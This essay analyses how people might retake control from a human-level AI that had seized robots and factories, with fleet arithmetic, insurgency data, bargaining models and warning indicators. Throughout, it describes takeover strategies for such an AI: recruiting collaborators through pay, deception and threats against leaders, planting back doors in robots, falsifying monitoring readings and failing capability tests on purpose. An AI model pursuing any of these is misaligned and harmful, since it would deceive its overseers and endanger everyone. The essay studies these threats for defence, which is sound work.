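The three-shift figures assume that robots hardly ever stop. If a robot patrolled for two hours and then charged for two, it would cover only a shift and a half a day, and the controller would need 109 million robots to satisfy Quinlivan's rule. Swapping batteries would avoid most of that delay, but people or other machines would have to do the swapping.

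Working longer hours also wears robots out faster. If a robot lasts two years on eight-hour days, a fleet of 164 million needs 82 million replacements a year. A third as many robots working around the clock would wear out three times as fast, so they would need the same number of replacements. Even if humanoid production doubled every year from its 2026 level, it would take almost 11 years to reach 82 million a year.

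Robots would save more on rotation. Quinlivan calculated that an army needs five soldiers for each one deployed if they serve six-month tours with two years at home in between. This is why he thought some countries were too populous for outsiders to control. An AI controller would need spare robots and workshops, but it would not need to keep most of its force at home.

Energy wouldn't be a limit either. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman estimated that capturing 5 or 10 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10,000 human-sized robots per person, if they were as efficient as human bodies. Quinlivan's rule would require only one robot per 50 people.

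The controller would need the full 164 million only if people resisted everywhere at once. If 30 percent of humanity resisted and the rest needed no more policing than Americans do, 62 million would be enough, and longer shifts could reduce that number. But 20 per 1,000 inhabitants may be too low for places that resist. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* found that foreign forces ruling by coercion needed more troops per inhabitant than those that tried to win people over, and an AI would be more foreign than almost any human ruler.

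Many of the soldiers in Quinlivan's cases were protecting civilians from insurgents. A controller that cared little about governing could also reduce the number by abandoning most towns and guarding only its own sites and the people who worked there.

### What surveillance would change

Human governments have usually depended on civilians to tell them who the insurgents are. RAND found that people are generally more willing to report insurgents when the government is doing well at security. Cameras, phones and electronic payments would give an AI controller much of this information without anyone's cooperation, and would reduce the protection that hiding gives guerrillas in the attrition models.

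In the past, secret police ran short of people to read and listen. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, one for every 180 inhabitants. To match that worldwide, the controller would need about 46 million copies working on nothing else. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI's hardware in 2025 could run 7 million digital workers, though the estimate's range includes 46 million. If 7 million copies divided their time equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get 74 seconds of attention a day.

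Simpler software could decide whom to watch more closely, but many of the people it flagged would not be fighters, because active fighters are rare. Suppose one person in 500 is a fighter, and the software flags 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. In a city of a million people, it would flag 1,900 fighters and almost 10,000 others. About 500 copies of the AI could divide up the flagged people, spend an hour on each, and finish within a day, which no human secret police could do so cheaply.

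The controller would still have to catch the people it had identified. Robots with clumsy hands would struggle to arrest thousands of people. If the controller sent drones to kill everyone the software flagged, five out of six victims would be innocent, and people who had kept out of the fighting would learn that obedience didn't protect them.

People can also leave their phones at home and pass messages in person, although this makes large operations slow to organise. Surveillance would be weakest in the countryside, where insurgents already do best. Insurgents have rarely won in urbanised, middle-income countries, where the controller would have the most cameras. The controller would also have to guard those cameras and keep them powered and repaired.

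### How insurgents have won

The insurgencies that RAND studied lasted a median of ten years. Governments became slightly more likely to win as time passed, so insurgents can't count on winning just by surviving.

Insurgents with a sanctuary, a place to rest and train out of the government's reach, won 23 of the 52 conflicts that had a clear winner, while those without one won 3 of 22. A sanctuary didn't improve their chances when the host country merely couldn't expel them, which suggests that the host's support mattered more than the hiding place. If an AI controller ruled one country, neighbouring countries could still provide a sanctuary. If it ruled every country, people would have only places that it hadn't searched or didn't think worth holding.

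Help from foreign governments made a similar difference. Insurgents with a state sponsor won about two conflicts for every one they lost, but only one for every four they lost if the sponsor withdrew completely. Those with little or no outside support won 3 and lost 18. Part of this gap may exist because states prefer to back insurgents who already look strong. Even so, a resistance to an AI that controlled the whole world would resemble the group with little or no outside support, and its odds may be worse, since the winners in that group were fighting human governments that could lose the will to fight.

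France left Algeria mainly because the war had become too costly and divisive at home. RAND found that foreign powers supporting a government against insurgents often lose patience in this way. An AI controller would have no voters or grieving families, and no home country to withdraw to. In that respect it would be more like a dictatorship fighting on its own soil than a colonial power. In the insurgencies RAND studied, autocracies won 19 and lost 14, while colonial governments won 2 and lost 6.

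Beating the fighters might still not end the resistance. RAND concluded that an insurgency doesn't fully end until the government deals with the grievances behind it. Peru's Shining Path guerrillas, for example, re-emerged after the government had apparently defeated them. An AI controller could offer people food and comfort, but it couldn't offer them self-government without giving up some control. It would probably face small attacks for decades, though it might tolerate them.

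### Soldiers who refuse to shoot

Unarmed campaigns against governments have often done better than armed ones. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 (Epicenter, *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*). *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) covers 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 565 had ended. A campaign counted as a success if it overthrew a government or won independence within a year of its peak.

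| | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | Under 34% | 8% |

Nonviolent campaigns were most successful in the 1990s, when 65 percent won. Chenoweth thinks their success rate has since fallen mainly because the movements changed. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Movements also relied more on street marches than on strikes, organised through social media that governments can watch, and more often had violent fringes. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* gives an even worse recent record, with governments defeating about 90 percent of mass movements for democracy since 2010. The two sources don't cover quite the same movements, but both show a steep decline in success.

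A resistance movement's size matters largely because a big movement can win over people the government needs. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners came to support the campaign against apartheid. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

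Soldiers' refusal to follow orders has to spread to make a difference. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square anyway.

Automated forces would remove even this unreliable check. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that leaders could avoid this by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. They worried mainly about a small group of humans using AI to take power, but the check also disappears if the AI itself gives the orders, because the robots have no relatives in the crowd and won't desert after a massacre.

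If rival AI systems controlled the robots, people could still try to persuade or bargain with one of them. But if all the robots ran copies of the same model, an argument that failed with one would probably fail with the rest.

Shooting unarmed protesters has often brought larger crowds onto the streets. The same could happen if robots did the shooting, and the crowds could be enormous, since 2.7 percent of humanity is 221 million people. But a crowd could not win by shaming robots, as it sometimes can with human troops. It would have to withhold something the controller needed, so strikes would be much more useful than marches for as long as the controller depended on human workers.

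### What a resistance could achieve

Resistance could make some places not worth holding. At Quinlivan's rate, holding a city of a million people would take 20,000 robots, plus 10,000 replacements a year if each robot lasts two years. If the city's workers contributed less to the AI than those robots could elsewhere, the AI would do better to leave. It might instead destroy the city, but it would have less reason to do so if people didn't attack its supply lines.

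An AI in control of a city might make concessions to workers it couldn't replace, as long as they stayed there. In February 2020, striking hospital workers in Hong Kong made the government close all but three of its border checkpoints with mainland China. The AI might likewise restore a city's water supply to keep a mine open.

Agreements of this kind could be temporary. Sri Lanka gave the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army, control of a semi-autonomous zone in 2002. The Tigers kept fighting, and by 2009 government forces had crushed them. If an AI controller made a similar deal and its robot fleet doubled every two years, the fleet would be about 11 times as large after the same seven years. The delay would help people only if the controller was running out of something it couldn't make, or if people were gaining strength faster than it was.

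People could use the time to protect farms, clinics and workshops that didn't depend on the controller. Chenoweth notes that the Indian independence movement and Poland's Solidarity gained strength by building their own institutions. Gandhi considered this work as important as refusing to cooperate. Independent farms would also let people strike for longer, because the controller couldn't starve them as quickly.

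Hidden workshops could supply a small resistance but hardly an army. Ukrainian troops ordered about 2,000 drones a day through their points market in 2026, and matching that would take 100 workshops each building 20 a day. Surveillance would also shrink the network. If each workshop had a 2 percent chance of being discovered every month, 78 percent would survive a year. At 10 percent a month, only 28 percent would.

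Taking the controller's factories and data centres would be much harder. RAND cites the insurgency expert Bard O'Neill, who argued that insurgents without a neighbouring sanctuary must hope that the government is inept and its army loses the will to fight. Robots don't lose the will to fight, so a resistance with no free territory behind it would need another way to stop them. It might be able to exploit a shared fault if it already had people close to the important sites. It would have a better chance if a country outside the controller's reach could send an army, with the resistance guiding the soldiers and keeping the local power stations running.

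## Human collaborators and divided states

A collaborator is a person, company or state that works for the AI controller by choice, for pay or under threat. A country that could send an army to help the resistance might make a deal with the controller instead, and so might companies and individuals. Collaborators could do much of what the controller can't yet do for itself, and with enough of them, people would be fighting on both sides of the war.

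### How a controller could win helpers

The simplest way for an AI to recruit human collaborators is to pay them. Shulman told Patel that an AI could steal money to hire people for particular jobs, though even tens of billions of dollars wouldn't build a national army. An AI that already ran factories wouldn't need to steal, because it could pay in goods.

People hired by an AI might not know who they were working for. Patel imagined an AI that rented a server farm while posing as the Yakuza, Japan's organised crime groups. Karnofsky suggested in Cold Takes that factory workers might unwittingly build robots with hidden back doors. He added that if a human ally officially owned the AI's headquarters, the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger. Such deception works best before open fighting, since some helpers would quit once they found out.

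Shulman thought that an AI with access to enough computers could know where a national leader was at a given moment and credibly threaten to kill them. Some leaders who would risk an army might give in to a threat to their own lives.

Other people would help because they believed in the AIs' cause. Karnofsky imagined AI systems telling people, perhaps sincerely, that they would probably end up in charge and would then treat their helpers better. Shulman suggested that the AIs might also argue that they never elected the officials who gave them orders. Human-level AI could make this case about as well as a good politician, which would win over some people but far from everyone. Shulman said that people resist persuasion a lot and that propaganda is no "magic weapon".

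The main attraction for governments would probably be technology. Shulman's example is an AI that escapes while the United States and its allies are ahead, then approaches North Korea, Russia or China. It asks for workers and sites where it can build robots and server farms. In return it offers the technology to catch up, starting with something the government can immediately verify is valuable. If the government hesitates, the AI can point out that another country may accept. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army.

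A human-level AI would have less to sell than the far more capable AI Shulman had in mind, because a country's own engineers could eventually develop anything it offered. But a government losing a war may not have time to wait for them, and an AI with working factories could deliver drones and motors immediately.

An AI could also ask a government to protect it. Karnofsky described AI systems that defend a piece of territory, perhaps with a government's help, until they can do enough damage that other countries hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. Outsiders might see the AI gathering resources and breaking some rules but not be sure how dangerous it was.

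### A war with people on both sides

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains several stories about how AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone. In one, an AI that runs a social media service sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company. The employee wants the money and is afraid to refuse, so he hands over a copy of the company's most advanced system. The two AI systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots.

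In one scenario, more than a few percent of humanity, but less than half, accept the AI systems as the new government. The staff of the company that made the robots accept AI rule because they know what the machines can do. A world war follows between supporters and opponents of AI rule, and the supporters win. They live pleasantly until the AI systems have built an economy that doesn't need them, and then the AI systems kill them.

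Critch and Tsimerman present this story as a possibility rather than a forecast, and its AI systems are superhuman. But collaborators could matter even if they were a small share of humanity. Three percent is about 246 million people, while Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions. The controller would still need people with the right skills, and a few thousand chip engineers could be more useful to it than millions of supporters without them.

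In another of their stories, the conflict starts between people. Robotics companies become able to defend themselves, and their employees come to trust the company more than the government. Those who disagree resign, which leaves a more hostile workforce. Political parties take opposite sides, and eventually governments and companies go to war. If an AI had secretly taken over such a company, its staff might fight for the AI while believing they were defending their employer.

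### Why states might settle early

Suppose two states could defeat the controller together, but neither could alone. Each must choose to fight or settle. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for the state making the choice.

| | The other state fights | The other state settles |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 3 | 0 |
| Settle | 4 | 1 |

A state does best by settling while the other fights, because it avoids the war and gets generous treatment from a controller that still has an enemy to beat. Once both have settled, the controller no longer has to be generous to either. Each state gets one point more by settling, whatever the other does, so both settle and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by fighting together.

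Allies could reduce the reward for settling alone by agreeing beforehand to cut off trade with any state that settled. If the reward fell from 4 to 2, each state would do better to fight whenever it thought the other was more than 50 percent likely to fight. Proof that the controller had cheated an earlier partner would have a similar effect.

Agreement gets harder as more states have to take part. If ten states must all hold out, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Most of the large data centres are in the United States and China, so an early shutdown might need only a few governments to agree, but a controller looking for a refuge needs just one government to accept it.

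States may also be too afraid of each other to cooperate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war between states before one of them develops superintelligence. Governments preparing for such a war might see the controller as a useful ally against their rival.

Shulman compared this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. The Spaniards were so outnumbered that they would have lost if everyone had fought them. Better weapons let them win local battles, and peoples who already resented the Aztecs joined them. Most of the fighters who brought down the empire were locals, and the Spaniards gradually subjugated them too.

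The allies' choice was less foolish than it looks in hindsight, because Tlaxcala, the most important ally, had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and kept some privileges under Spanish rule. Smallpox also killed a great many people during the war, so alliances alone don't explain the result. But the example shows how a government could help a dangerous newcomer because it is more worried about its neighbour.

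### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025, Smith and colleagues began running an exercise in which players advised the US president during an attack by rogue AI agents. They ran the same two-hour scenario four times with different participants, 50 in all.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
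| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

In the first turn, participants learned that a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

The advice depended on whom the participants suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act before China could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess would have been very damaging.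 Participants also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The second turn was set a week later. Participants received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew what they wanted. All four groups now said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They also all wanted to attack the AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

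Much of what they needed didn't exist, including a list of the systems most at risk and a good way to shut down only the dangerous ones, many of which might come from foreign manufacturers. They wanted a quick way to analyse AI models, communications that the AI hadn't compromised, and backups for finance, food and health care. They also wanted a channel to China set up before any crisis, and ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the chaos.

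Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and couldn't agree. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

Participants in the exercise were told that AI agents were responsible, but in reality this would probably be harder to establish. A controller that had compromised the investigators' computers could keep blaming China. The exercise suggests that American advisers would want China's help, but it can't show whether China would give it, because nobody played the Chinese government. The agents also never communicated, so no one had to decide whether to accept an offer from them.

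### AI systems on different sides

The AI systems could also split into factions. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* criticizes Karnofsky's argument for assuming that AI systems can coordinate fluidly across their whole population.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein discusses what could stop AI systems from coordinating. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets facing a mob of twenty, who can overpower him only if they act together. An AI considering rebellion would face a similar problem if people were likely to delete whichever system moved first. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with varied designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to coordinate. He also suggests giving each one a strong national identity, perhaps with some legal rights.

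National loyalty might prevent a worldwide AI rebellion, but it would also give each government a more willing army to use against the others. AI systems may also be better than people at making agreements with one another. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, as a way to make commitments verifiable. Two AI systems that could inspect each other might trust an alliance that two human governments would not.

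Even AI systems that stayed out of the war would help people a lot. In the earlier attrition example, people would need 350,000 soldiers instead of 700,000 if half the robots and half the factories stayed neutral. An AI that took people's side could also warn them of attacks, run power stations and pilot drones.

People would have to work out whether an AI that offered help was sincere, and what it would want afterwards. If it did most of the fighting, it might finish the war with most of the robots, leaving people in much the same position as Tlaxcala. They would be safer with several AI allies, none of which could win alone, or with an ally whose computers and power supply stayed under human control.

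### When a settlement beats fighting

Wars destroy things that both sides value, so there should usually be some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon illustrates this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two players dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each player on average, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

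The same reasoning applies to people and an AI controller. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100 and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each side. If people have a chance p of winning, they should refuse any share below 100p − 20, and the controller should refuse to leave them more than 100p + 20.

| People's chance of winning | Least they should accept | Most the controller should leave them |
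|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 80 |
| 40% | 20 | 60 |
| 10% | 0 | 30 |

The more damage a fight would do to both sides, the more room they have for agreement, so the threat of mutual ruin is a reason to settle. But both sides need to roughly agree on who would win. If people and the controller each think they have an 80 percent chance, each will demand at least 60 percent of what is at stake, and both demands can't be met.

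Fearon argued that talking may not resolve such a disagreement, because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and can get a better deal by exaggerating. Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between people and AI, because tests of AI ability can't be converted into odds of winning a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. He also expects many people to be overconfident because they don't believe AI could be a real opponent. Their overconfidence might fade quickly after the controller won a few battles, but by then people would have less to bargain with.

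### Whether either side could trust the other

Two sides can agree about who would win and still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Goldstein mainly worries that AI will keep getting stronger. An AI whose intelligence stays at human level would shift the balance of power in the same way if the factories it controls keep growing.

Suppose people have a 40 percent chance of winning this year but only 10 percent next year. By the table, the controller could offer them 40 now, and both sides should prefer that to war. Next year the controller would expect 70 from fighting but only 60 from the deal, so it would break the deal or demand new terms. If it then left people with nothing, they would get 40 in total. If they fought now and the result lasted ten years, they would get an average of 20 a year, or 200 in total. Fighting would be better for them even if the controller gave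 them all 100 in the first year and nothing afterwards.

A lasting settlement would therefore have to limit the controller's growth. Then people would keep their 40 percent chance, and the controller would gain nothing by breaking the deal. But inspectors would need to find hidden factories, and the controller would have to accept being weaker than it could otherwise become.

Agreement is especially difficult when the two sides are bargaining over a source of power. Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch. If the AI in control accepts one, it immediately becomes weaker and has no protection if people later use the switch. Retaking control means gaining this kind of power over AI, so a compromise would more likely leave people with some territory and supplies than with control.

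A more modest agreement could limit how the two sides fight. Schelling thought that enemies hold back at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, partly because each side can answer a violation in kind. Goldstein worries that these boundaries will be missing, since AI may have no cities or civilians to protect. That is less of a problem with a controller that owns factories, because people could spare its chip plants as long as it spared their water works. Goldstein mentions a similar proposal from the physicist Leo Szilard, which would mean publishing "price lists" that match each human city with a particular group of computers.

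Trade might give people and AI a reason to stay at peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law pushes them towards conflict. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals will want to switch it off or reprogram it, and the AI will want to prevent that. Each side then does best by striking decisively, although both would be better off at peace. The threat of legal penalties would do little to deter the AI, because it already expects people to switch it off.

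Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, so that they can make many small trades with people. For example, people might provide computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each trade would leave both sides a little richer, and a war would prevent any later trades. A contract never to destroy each other wouldn't be enough to prevent a war, since after a breach there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit.

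Courts could hardly enforce contracts with a controller that already ran the police. But small, repeated exchanges can be partly self-enforcing. If a town sent repair crews to a power station each week in return for that week's water, either side could stop as soon as the other cheated, so neither would lose much to cheating.

This works only while people have something the controller wants. Salib and Goldstein think that could last a long time, even if AI becomes better than people at every valuable task. Suppose a robot can load 20 trucks a day or build 10 motors, while a person can load 10 trucks or build one motor. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up half a motor for every truck it loads, while the person gives up only a tenth. Both sides gain if people load trucks and the controller gives them, say, a quarter of a motor for each truck.

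But the controller might gain even more by taking the land and electricity that people depend on. Another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories ends with most people starving because covering farmland with solar panels has become more profitable than growing food, though no one intended to kill them. People who traded with a controller would therefore do well to ask for payment in things they could keep using if it stopped trading, such as wells, tools and medicines.

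## When the gap in force would become unbridgeable

People can get a settlement that limits the AI's growth only while they can still threaten the AI or withhold something it needs. At some point they can no longer do either, and they may not notice when that happens. The point of no return is the time after which no feasible human effort would retake control, even if the AI has not yet acted openly.

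Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote AI 2027, argued in *The date of AI Takeover* that this date matters more than the day an AI visibly rules the world, and that it might come years earlier. He gave three examples. In the first, a company has contained a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to make safe, but its rivals are about to release their own. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that politicians won't slow them down or keep them out of powerful positions. In the third, persuasion software has made public debate so tribal that no government takes the danger seriously.

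The example with weaker AI fits the human-level case best because it requires neither superhuman ability nor a rebellion. People would keep handing over factories, police work and weapons until they could no longer take them back.

Kokotajlo asked when people would lose the ability to reduce the risk from AI in general. Retaking control by force is a narrower question, and people could lose that ability later, since those who had failed to prevent a takeover might still win a war afterwards. The date depends on the people as well as the AI. If two countries use the same AI but only one has trained crews who can cut the power to every data centre by hand, that country has more time.

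### Where writers put the point

Shulman told Patel that the decisive loss comes when AI systems break into the software that people use to control them, which would be very early. But people could still destroy the servers at that stage, so for human-level AI, losing the software looks more like the start of a limited period in which people can still retake control. They can switch off the power if they find out in time. Otherwise, they will keep building the robots that make switching it off impossible.

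One participant in an online forum argued that an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its own electricity, so a takeover would probably have to wait until hundreds of thousands of human-level robots worked in factories. Another replied that the AI would inherit the world's solar panels, chips and warehouses, and would need only one working site to start from. The first participant then suggested a bare minimum of a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen capable robots, but still thought it would be hard for the AI to keep going for more than a few years with 10,000 robots.

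Both were imagining a world without people. If people were alive and hostile, a single site would be an easy target, so the larger number seems closer to what a controller would need in a war. Factories and warehouses received perhaps 4,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. If that rate doubled every year, deliveries would total 300,000 in a little under five years, though today's humanoids couldn't do most of the work.

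In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a much later stage, when AI has reached supremacy in AI production and human help only reduces output. She wrote that it would then be "trivial" for AI systems to take over. By then every country would depend on a fully automated military. She reasons that running mines, chip factories and power plants without people takes such varied skills that AI and robots would also beat people at practically any physical task with a measurable result. This is probably right, but it gives the latest date at which the gap would become unbridgeable rather than a likely one, because a controller could become unbeatable while human workers were still somewhat useful to it.

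*AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" point of no return, when people could in theory turn the AI systems off but governments no longer have the will to do it. A commenter objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence can't mark a point of *no* return.

Events in 2026 support the commenter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of complaints about Anthropic by the critic Nathan Calvin. One is that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Yet by September, after a series of incidents of AI misbehavior, Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026).

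There may be no clear point at which the gap becomes unbridgeable. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can have it at one level and lose it at another. One group can also have control while another doesn't. A country might lose control of its police to an AI but keep control of its water supply, or lose control of everything while its neighbours stay free. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, because disruption alone can stop people from getting what they need. A war that ruined both sides would be an example.

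For human-level AI, the point of no return most likely falls between the loss of software control and supremacy in production, and closer to self-sufficiency than to either. That range is wide, and several other factors would affect where the point falls within it.

### Six indicators

The table lists six measurable conditions that would affect whether people could win. The levels in the last column come from the attrition, strike and insurgency examples, so they are rough guides.

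| Indicator | Measure | Late 2026 | Direction | Level that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour still needed | Output lost if everyone stopped work | 100 percent in every major sector | Likely to fall first in AI research | Machines replace themselves as fast as they wear out |
| Robot output | New robots a day that can fight, compared with the number people can destroy | About 175 humanoids a day, hardly any able to fight, plus tens of thousands of ground robots a year in Ukraine | Rising fast | 5,000 a day against 500,000 soldiers, or fewer if the fleet is already large |
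| Weapons that obey people | Share that people can fire or stop with the AI switched off | Nearly all | Falling slowly | Less than half, in both existing weapons and new production |
| Nuclear launch | States with crews, orders and warnings that AI can't alter | All nine seem to need people to launch, but warning is partly automated | Launch steady, more AI in warning and planning | None |
| Dispersal of computing | Number of sites to disable, and how long repairs take | About 90 percent of surveyed capacity in the US and China | More sites, with plans to hide or bury some | Repairs keep most of it running despite strikes |
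| Industry outside AI control | Drones, motors and chips made where the controller has no reach | All of it, since no AI controller exists | Likely to shrink as factories automate | Too little to supply an offensive |

AI research is the field most likely to be the first that can do without human labour, but even there, Cotra thinks agents would get stuck within weeks if they had to replace all the human researchers today. According to Calvin's list, Claude already "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. No comparable figure exists for mining or electrical repair, where people would have the most leverage in a war.

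The halfway mark for weapons assumes that both sides' machines are equally good and equally well supplied. If so, the side with more machines wins under either of Lanchester's laws. Production also matters, because a side with 60 percent of today's drones but 10 percent of the factories would not stay ahead for long.

An AI wouldn't need to pass all six levels, and some matter much more than others. Robot output deserves a closer look because it can grow quickly.

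### From 50 robots a day to 5,000

Suppose factories that an AI will later control make 50 combat robots a day. That is about 18,000 a year, which is in the same range as Ukraine's output of ground robots. In the attrition example, 500,000 soldiers could just destroy 5,000 new robots a day. If output doubles every *D* years, it reaches that level after

D × log₂(5,000 ÷ 50) = 6.6 × D years,

so yearly doubling takes about 6.6 years.

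But this date is too late, because it leaves out the robots the factories would already have built. The attrition example started with a fleet of 100,000, which is 20 days' output at 5,000 a day. A controller that had been building robots for years would have many more.

If robots last two years on average, half the fleet breaks down each year. When the fleet also grows at a rate that doubles it yearly (0.69 a year), new production has to cover both:

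yearly output = (0.69 + 0.5) × fleet

The fleet of working robots is about 306 times daily output. At 5,000 robots a day, the fleet would number 1.5 million, and people would need about 3.6 million soldiers to beat it instead of 700,000. An army of 700,000 would no longer be enough once output passed roughly 980 a day, after 4.3 years.

People might also need two years to build drone factories outside the AI's reach and train an army. If so, they would have to start 2.3 years from now, when output would be only about 250 robots a day and the danger would still look manageable.

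| Doubling time | Output reaches 5,000 a day | 700,000 soldiers are no longer enough | Latest start for two years of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 2.4 years | 5 months |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 years | 13.3 years | 7.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 years | 40 years | 21 years | 19 years |

The doubling time affects the date far more than the other inputs. If factories started at 100 robots a day instead of 50, every date in the yearly row would come one year sooner. If each soldier destroyed only a third as many robots, which is closer to Ukraine's record against drones, 500,000 soldiers could keep up with about 1,700 a day, and output would reach that level a year and a half sooner. But doubling every six months instead of every two years would move the same date by ten years. Researchers can't yet say which doubling time is closer to the truth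 for automated factories, so a single forecast date doesn't deserve much trust.

Preparation time is the easiest input for people to change. If already having trained crews, stocks of parts and some independent drone plants cut it from two years to six months, they could wait a year and a half longer before deciding.

### Why waiting favours the side that is growing

With yearly doubling, people would need about 570,000 soldiers after four years and 1.1 million after five. To win a year later with the same number of soldiers, they would have to make each soldier about 3.5 times as good at destroying robots. That could be very hard, since even Ukraine's much larger drone orders in 2026 didn't raise Russian casualties for long.

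People gain from waiting if their side grows faster. Suppose the controller's output doubles every two years and free countries' output doubles every year. The controller's lead then halves every two years. A controller that starts out making eight times as many drones as the free countries would lose its lead in six years, provided it didn't attack them first. People would gain even more by waiting if the controller couldn't replace its worn-out robots.

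Delay benefits people even when they are falling behind, because it gives them time to find out whether there is an enemy. Bombing a country's data centres because of a false alarm would also be a disaster. Waiting longer would give people better evidence but might leave them less able to act on it.

### Which readings an AI could hide

New factories and large server farms are hard to hide because they need land, power lines and machinery, and their suppliers keep records. But looking at a robot factory from outside doesn't show whose orders the robots will follow. A drone that secretly takes orders from an AI can obey people until the fighting starts, so "nearly all" in the table means only that people have seen no general refusal.

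Nobody has a reliable test for that kind of hidden disloyalty. Cotra wrote in September that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish the results of behavioural tests on their models, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes.

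People might not notice when AI stops needing human labour, even if no AI deceives them. Cotra points out that nobody would bother to hand a whole job to AI that could only barely do it. Machines might therefore become able to keep a power station running without people before anyone realises it. Governments could test for this ability by running a few plants without staff for a week at a time, although an AI that wanted people to feel safe could fail on purpose.

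People can also hide readings from each other. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which may be a fair reason. But the redactions leave outsiders unable to check one of the best early signs that growth is about to speed up, and nuclear command systems are even more secret.

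An AI that had broken into the monitoring software could falsify several readings at once. People would need some checks that don't depend on that software, such as inspectors who count robots in person and pilots who regularly fly with the AI switched off.

### METR's October review

The most direct outside judgment of the danger in late 2026 is METR's review, published on 20 October, of part of Anthropic's August report on its own models. In that part, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary.

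In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or training in good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

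The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The review also wasn't about a war, and a model can be dangerous in many ways even if it can't run a mine.

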